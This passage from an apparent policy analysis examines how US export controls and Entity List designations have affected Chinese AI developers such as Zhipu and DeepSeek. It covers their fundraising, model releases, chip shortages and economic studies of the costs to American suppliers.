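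The technical report for DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, is less open to these suspicions. In it, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. This is close to direct evidence that access to chips affects model quality, though DeepSeek did not say how many chips it would have bought without the controls.

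### Zhipu since its listing

Zhipu is a useful test of what the Entity List adds, because BIS has not listed some rivals of similar size. Zhipu has had no visible trouble raising money since BIS listed it in January 2025. Within about two months, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had put in about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million). On 8 January 2026 Zhipu became the first large Chinese AI developer to go public, in Hong Kong, with a market value of $7 billion. CAISI put its value at $65 billion that July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million.

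Being on the Entity List may still have made Zhipu less attractive to investors. MiniMax, a competitor that was not on the list, began trading in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu, and its shares roughly doubled on the first day while Zhipu's rose 13 per cent. But investors could have preferred MiniMax because it had many more foreign consumers.

Designation does not appear to have crippled Zhipu, which has kept releasing models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes four of them among the key open-weight releases since the listing: GLM-4.5 in July 2025, and GLM-5, 5.2 and 5.3 in February, June and August 2026. Before the listing, Zhipu was one of several good Chinese laboratories. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out.

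Zhipu has also kept its customers. CAISI reports that its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, including the year after BIS listed it. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that Zhipu was winning government business in South-East Asia, the Middle East and Africa. OpenAI had reason to exaggerate, because it competes for the same contracts and wanted American support, but a listing does not prohibit foreign governments from buying from Zhipu.

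Chips have been harder to get. In January 2026 Zhipu cut daily sales of its subscription for programmers to a fifth of their previous level because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The same month it released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. That was an achievement, though such image models are much smaller than its flagship language models. The Reuters report suggests that Zhipu still relies on American chips abroad for its largest runs. If so, the company was able to rent them for almost two years despite the listing.

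Moonshot is not on the Entity List, but it also depends on overseas computing power and fears losing it. Moonshot and Zhipu have taken turns leading the world's open-weight models. Zhipu might have done even better without the listing. As a listed company, it cannot receive the H200s that BIS has licensed for others, but this disadvantage has been small because few of those chips have reached anyone in China. The general rules on chips and rentals seem to matter far more to an AI developer than being listed.

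### Studies of listed companies and their suppliers

Economists have studied the effects of listings more systematically, mostly outside AI. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that Chinese companies that the United States had restricted then produced fewer and lower-quality patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors.

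The result is plausible for industrial companies with US research partners, but it is a weak guide to Zhipu or DeepSeek. Both mostly employ researchers in China and publish their work as papers and model weights, so a study of patents could miss either a slowdown or a success. BIS also often lists companies because they are advancing quickly, so a listed firm may have been on a different path from its unlisted competitors before the restriction.

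Listings also hurt American suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined American companies whose customers in China had become subject to export controls, and compared their share prices with what the wider market would have predicted. The average supplier lost 2.5 per cent of its market value, or $857 million, and total losses came to about $130 billion. The suppliers' profits and employment also fell, as did bank lending to them. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they found replacements at home or in friendly countries.

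The $130 billion is what investors expected to lose over many years, so it can't be compared with a year's lost sales. Nvidia gave a more direct figure for AI chips in its accounts, where it estimated that the H20 restriction cost it about $8 billion of sales in the quarter that ended in July 2025, on top of the stock it had written off. A supplier loses much less from a control when it has a waiting list than when its factories have spare capacity, and demand elsewhere was so strong that Nvidia's total revenue still rose to a record $46.7 billion.

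### What DeepSeek shows

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. R1 could reason through difficult problems roughly as well as OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in preview four months earlier. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 had cost only $294,000, using 512 H800s. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, or even that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to find better methods. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure that May, shortly after they had cost his company billions of dollars.

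Supporters of the controls see DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as evidence that BIS drew its 2022 thresholds badly. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the first controls allowed, and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had acquired about 10,000 A100s before any controls existed. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the two companies had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China.

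They also argue that DeepSeek's efficiency was nothing exceptional. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that month that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs over that time. American companies could adopt DeepSeek's methods and apply them to more chips. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and wants stricter controls, but CAISI's later findings on V4 Pro were similar. The model had a real cost advantage, but not one that makes chips unimportant. It was cheaper to run than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

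DeepSeek's record since then looks more like that of a company short of chips than one that has learned to do without them. Almost 16 months passed between V3 and V4. In that time, DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Huawei's processors and returned to Nvidia's, and it blamed limited computing power for V3.2's gaps in knowledge. American policy may not explain the whole delay, because Chinese officials had reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. Had it been free to choose, it might have moved faster with the Nvidia chips it had.

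The supporters therefore have the better explanation of the 2025 models, but the critics are right that the controls could not keep Chinese companies from building models close to the frontier. DeepSeek built V3 in 2024 with a talented team and 2,048 second-best chips. The leaders' training runs have grown enormously since then, and matching them now takes far more chips than DeepSeek used.
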